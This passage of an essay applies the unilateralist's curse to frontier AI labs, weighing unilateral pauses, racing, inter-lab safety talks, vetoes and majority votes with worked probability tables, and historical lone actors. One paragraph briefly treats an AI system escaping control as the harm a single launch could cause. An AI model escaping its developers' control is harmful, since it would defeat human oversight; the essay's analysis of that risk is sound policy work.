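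Alexander wants a global pause but, as Mowshowitz summarizes him, thinks one is unlikely. In his view, much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on careful companies doing as well as they can without a pause, and they would give up that chance if they stopped alone. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for that. He is unsure, but still expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help whether a global pause fails or succeeds.

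A lab that pauses alone removes itself from the group of possible launchers but can't stop the others from launching. With five altruistic labs, removing one at random lowers the chance of a wrongful launch from 58% to 50%. If the most worried lab withdraws, the chance doesn't change, because the most optimistic lab is still there. Since worried labs are the most likely to pause, this supports Alexander's doubts about what a pause would achieve directly.

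A pause could achieve more by changing what the others do. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped research on making AI more capable, defines the pause to suit its own organization, and moves staff to alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and to products. The lab offers to adapt the definition with other companies and countries, and it resumes training if nobody follows.

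This limits the losses from failure and could also inform rivals. A lab that gives up a commercial advantage shows its rivals how seriously it takes the danger, which may change their estimates of it more than a public statement would. Irving also disputes Alexander's game theory. A company that promises to pause if others do must act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do, so persuading a company to make such a promise is not necessarily easier than persuading it to pause.

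In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the plan Alexander wanted to protect. As he describes it, the careful labs race to widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become dangerous, work on making one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this plan is in practice the same as open nationalism about AI, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys."

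Buterin prefers to judge a course of action by what would happen if everyone treated one another that way. The principle of conformity rests on a similar thought, but his worry extends to opponents whose ideals are equally worthy, where even a side that has made no factual error could do great damage by insisting on winning.

Alexander answered with analogies, which Ben Pace quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). Alexander would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not ask one to disarm while its enemies stay armed. He opposes war, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender. Pace replied with his own analogies. In one, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and the safety company's staff are more upstanding. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

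The analogies differ mainly in how much harm the careful side would do by winning. A country that keeps its weapons can protect itself without using them, but a doomsday device is dangerous in anyone's hands. If a careful lab's launch would do 0.2 units of harm and a rival's would do 1, Alexander's reasoning holds at fairly modest odds that the rival would launch. If the careful lab's launch would do 0.9, the lab would have to be more than 90% sure that the rival would launch, and also sure that going first would stop it.

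### Capability jumps and how long leads last

That last condition may fail even when a lab is far ahead. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds independent discovery as another reason, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reached frontier-level reasoning with limited resources and far more efficient training. Even open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on some tasks. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) attributes to Anthropic a plan to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research, but objects that the lead would probably be less than a month.

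A short lead weakens the case for the safer lab going first more than it weakens the argument from the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, suppose that going first prevents the rival's launch only a quarter of the time, and that the harms add up if both launch. The careful lab then reduces expected harm by launching only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival would otherwise launch. If going first works less than a fifth of the time, launching never reduces expected harm, even if the rival is certain to launch otherwise. A one-month lead may also be too short for the safety research that was supposed to justify it.

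The value of winning is also in doubt. Mateusz, writing for the research organization Convergence Analysis, doubts that even a large technical advantage would let the United States impose its will on China. He points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the outcome it wanted. If states came to share that doubt, they would have less reason to race. But participants' beliefs drive a race, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a rival's first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

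The length of a lab's lead matters less to the curse than the kind of harm. Rivals who catch up within weeks can prevent one actor from dominating the rest. But if the danger is that a system escapes control, one launch may be enough to cause the harm, and a lead of a few days would give the most optimistic lab time to make that mistake. In that case, the spread of knowledge increases the risk, because each lab that catches up could also launch.

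## Who should decide instead: deference, vetoes and the record of acting alone

Many critics of the unilateralist's curse accept the mathematics but reject the remedy. If the most optimistic actor shouldn't decide, someone else must, and each alternative can fail in a different way.

Under the principle of conformity, an actor can share information, discount its own estimate or defer to a group. In the AI policy debate of 2026, these options correspond roughly to safety talks between labs, a stricter standard that a lab sets for itself, and legislation. The match isn't exact because these policies are also meant to restrain rivalry, which the curse doesn't cover.

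### Talks between labs

The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses the commitments on slowing AI development that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI that same month, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety.

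Labs that meet to compare evidence of danger can reduce one another's errors, but an outsider may struggle to distinguish these meetings from ones where labs agree to delay their products, which also reduces competition. In a passage of their 2013 draft that the published paper omits, Bostrom and colleagues raised the related worry that the principle of conformity could help already powerful groups coordinate. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. The public is better off if each boss withdraws whenever he sees fit, yet the bosses may sincerely believe that their cooperation serves the common good.

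In the basic model, labs that share their evidence and act on the average estimate cut the risk of a wrongful launch from 58% to about 1%, without having to agree on prices or release dates. A binding agreement to slow down does more to restrain labs that race for private gain, but it is the kind of agreement most exposed to an antitrust claim. An antitrust waiver that covers only sharing safety evidence would therefore help more with honest misjudgment than with racing.

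Scientific journals offer a precedent for an informal arrangement. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to seek outside advice on them. The agreement was not legally binding, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped lift the curse.

### A stricter standard of one's own

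A lab can avoid the antitrust problem by deciding on its own to require stronger evidence of safety than it would if no other lab could launch. This works only if people notice that others could also act, and raise their own standards enough in response.

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) studied whether people do so, running eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847 more. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while laypeople played economic games. In the cases studied, everyone who could impose an event on the group had the same goal but different information.

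Participants often went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes turned down an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, the fear of responsibility reduced this excess action.

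Baldava (2025), in *Unilateralist*, simulates one of the games. A reward is in box A or box B, with equal probability. Each player receives a private signal that points to one box and is 51% to 100% reliable. If at least one player chooses B, the whole group gets B. Otherwise, it gets A. Each player must decide how reliable a signal for B has to be before acting on it.

In Baldava's formula, which approximates the experimental data, the average player in a group of three with a prize of one cent acts on signals that are at least 76% reliable, very close to the 75% that is best for the group. A prize of one dollar raises this threshold to about 80%, which is slightly too cautious. With 40 players the best threshold is about 96%, but people raise theirs by only about one percentage point. If all 40 act on signals of 77% or more when the reward is in A, they wrongly open B about 90% of the time,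 compared with less than 10% at the 96% threshold.

So people seem to respond to the stakes more than to the number of others who could act. The few labs at the frontier resemble the small groups that did fairly well, and the many more developers who could publish a model's weights resemble the large groups that did badly. However, the players in the experiment had nothing to gain at one another's expense, so a lab with investors and rivals may be less careful than the small groups were.

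### Legislation and vetoes

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law for frontier labs. It would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," which means that companies bend regulation to serve themselves.

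Bostrom and colleagues accept that deferring to institutions may mean deferring to biased ones. Armstrong concluded in his 2016 response that where capture, corruption or mismanagement makes regulation ineffective, companies must take on the responsibility themselves. For example, he argued that the designers of leaded gasoline should have taken much more care, because governments in the 1920s had little ability to catch and control pollution and nobody else could correct the designers' mistake. He also thought large technology companies should take particular care, because they can bring a harmful but popular product to so many people that regulators are unlikely to get rid of it. If Sacks is right, his charge counts against this law, but it doesn't show that labs can safely rely on their own estimates.

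A different objection is that regulators will block too much. In a 2025 comment on *What if we just didn't build AGI*, Matthew Barnett disputed the idea that labs are stuck in a trap. He argued that their founders and staff would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, and that the benefits of AI would also spread widely. He concluded that labs race because they judge the risks and benefits differently. A later comment in the thread, apparently also by Barnett, mentions the unilateralist's curse by name and argues that it is a worry mainly when a project is harmful, that it usually helps good projects proceed, and that vetoes over good projects create a reverse curse.

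The first part of this argument fits the curse better than Barnett allows, because honest disagreement about facts among people who share the same risks is close to what the model assumes. Disagreement about how much the benefits matter is different, because then the actors aren't estimating the same quantity. A further comment, apparently by the same person, argued that labs would lobby for everyone to slow down if they really wanted it. The commenter knew of no such lobbying. The commitments of September 2026 weaken that point, though a company gives up less by making a public commitment than by actually pausing.

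The point about vetoes is right, and we can use the model to measure the size of the problem. Suppose five actors vote on a step, with errors as before. The table shows the results as the number of approvals needed rises.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a step worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a step worth +1 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 3% |
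| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

The top row shows the unilateralist's curse and the bottom row shows spoiling. A simple majority vote mostly avoids both because it in effect follows the median estimate, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, and one extreme opinion barely moves the median.

A majority isn't always the best rule, since wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back may not be equally bad. If harmful and good steps are equally common, requiring four approvals is better than requiring three only when wrongly going ahead is at least five times as bad. For unanimity to be better than four approvals, it must be about 150 times as bad. Someone who thinks a launch could end humanity might accept that ratio, but someone who expects the same model to bring forward cures for major diseases might not. Much of the dispute over vetoes is about this ratio, which the mathematics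 of the curse doesn't determine.

Amodei's plan is neither a vote nor a unanimity rule. A single regulator that judged no better than a lab would wrongly allow a step worth −1 about 16% of the time, and wrongly block one worth +1 equally often. If outside testing halved the spread of the regulator's errors, both error rates would fall to about 2%. But if a lab needed separate permission from three governments, each with the original error rate, at least one would block the +1 step about 40% of the time. The strength of the objection to vetoes therefore depends on how many bodies can block a step and how much they know.

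Mistakenly imposing a fixed waiting period does less damage than mistakenly vetoing a release, because the model arrives up to three months late instead of possibly never. The wait prevents harm only if someone uses it to look for problems and has the power to act on what they find.

Vetoes also let their holders protect private interests. The permanent members of the UN Security Council often defend their vetoes by appealing to the common good, and it is hard to know when to believe them. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. A lab or a state with a veto over a rival's launch could make similar claims.

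### Who belongs in the vote

A majority vote requires someone to decide who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues start with everyone capable of undertaking the initiative, partly because that group is often easy to identify. But they note that this excludes people who lack the means only because they judged the project harmful and never developed them, which biases the vote toward those who liked the idea enough to prepare for it.

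They were not writing about frontier labs, but the flaw looks serious there. Suppose 20 equally able organizations consider building a technology whose true value is −1. On average, about three will judge it worthwhile and build it. Those three would vote unanimously in favor of building it, although the other 17 had decided against it. Real labs also had other reasons to start, such as profit and distrust of rivals, but people who think nobody should build advanced AI still don't run frontier labs.

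Selection has probably made the labs optimistic as a group, so their agreement that a launch is safe is weaker evidence than it appears, while agreement that they should slow down is stronger evidence.

One might instead give a vote to everyone the decision would affect. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case where two of the three agents able to act are in favor, while almost all of the millions affected are opposed. A wider vote seems fairer there, but the public may lack the information it needs. The 2013 draft gives the example of scientists who know how to make HIV spread through the air and can't ask the public whether to publish the method without revealing it. The draft suggests that the scientists imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew about the method. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased AI models could do part of this job, since they can study a model without making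 it public.

A group may also have reason to exclude some actors that are capable of acting alone. If four of five nations agree to abide by a vote on geoengineering, and the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead regardless of the result, the four may reasonably exclude it from the vote. The same would apply to a lab that joined talks on a slowdown while reserving the right to launch. Excluding the lab would not stop it from launching, but would deny it a say in whether the others hold back.

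### When everyone makes the same mistake

A majority vote works because independent mistakes tend to cancel, but it can't correct a mistake that all the voters share. If five labs misread the evidence in exactly the same way, the risk that a step worth −1 goes ahead is 16% with or without a vote. If any two labs' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a vote lowers the risk from 41% to about 11%, which is still well above the 3% it achieves when errors are independent.

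Shared optimism is more dangerous. If all five labs overrate the step by 1 unit, on top of their separate errors, at least one goes ahead 97% of the time and a majority approves it half the time.

Frontier labs could easily make the same mistakes, since they use similar methods and read much of the same research. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, so the majority view is really one person's judgment. The commenter also cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who gives extra weight to agreement among forecasters who don't usually agree. Pressure to conform would destroy the independence that makes such agreement informative. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally," which is close to the slogan that Bostrom and colleagues use for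 deference.

Outside testers are most useful if they use different methods from the labs, because five labs that all pass their models on the same flawed test provide little more assurance than one.

### The record of acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the best-known objection to the principle of conformity. They concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had followed it, because dissenters often started what people now regard as progress despite opposition from most of their contemporaries. In the 2013 draft, they give the example of Galileo. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes around the Sun, an implication they call "embarrassing for our argumentation."

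The published paper drops the example of Galileo but keeps that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. These secret documents revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought a leak would do no good, so if he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this concession much further. It adds other people who did good by acting alone, among them Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be a false alarm in 1983. The post argues that society already discourages such people through group loyalty, the urge to conform and punishment, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. It also claims that people already understand the dangers in fields such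 as weapons technology, and that anyone who wants restraint should point to a specific harm.

Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. Past scholars may also have been so deferential to authority that the curse pushed them toward the right amount of independence. The draft adds that centuries of risky innovation may amount to one large gamble on science that succeeded by luck.

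These explanations lead to different advice. If humanity was lucky, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, removing the curse would help only where that deference has faded. Bostrom and colleagues think it may have faded in science, which now rewards originality and being first. The same seems true of AI companies, where the first to launch can win customers and prestige.

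Their answer about Ellsberg is less satisfying. They suggest he could have counted the views of outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the leak. But someone who can choose the voters can usually find a group that agrees with him. A lab determined to release a model could count the views of patients it might one day help. The principle constrains people only if they decide who has a say before they know how the vote will go.

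Several of the historical cases don't fit the model anyway. As another commenter on the LessWrong post argues, the Church didn't share Galileo's values, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Tubman and Schindler were also resisting people whose aims they rejected. Their success is weak evidence about what to do when well-meaning colleagues disagree.

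Armstrong's example of entrepreneurs is a better fit. A market economy needs people to pursue ideas that most others consider worthless. Most of those ideas really are worthless, so each entrepreneur has good reason to worry about the curse, but society gains from the few that succeed. This works as long as a failure costs much less than a success brings in.

Some commenters replying to the post argue that technology has changed this balance. One says that if the machine gun's inventor had held back, someone else would have invented it a little later, whereas a future AI-era invention could decide whether humanity survives. Another answers that people in every age could have said the same about their own inventions, and that no past innovation turned out really badly for humans in general. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a mistake had ended humanity, nobody would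 be left to record it.

The examples also involve different kinds of action. Petrov declined to pass on an alarm that could have led to nuclear war, and Ellsberg gave the public information it could use to judge its government. Both men have more in common with an AI company employee who reveals a hidden safety problem than with a lab that launches a model over its peers' objections.
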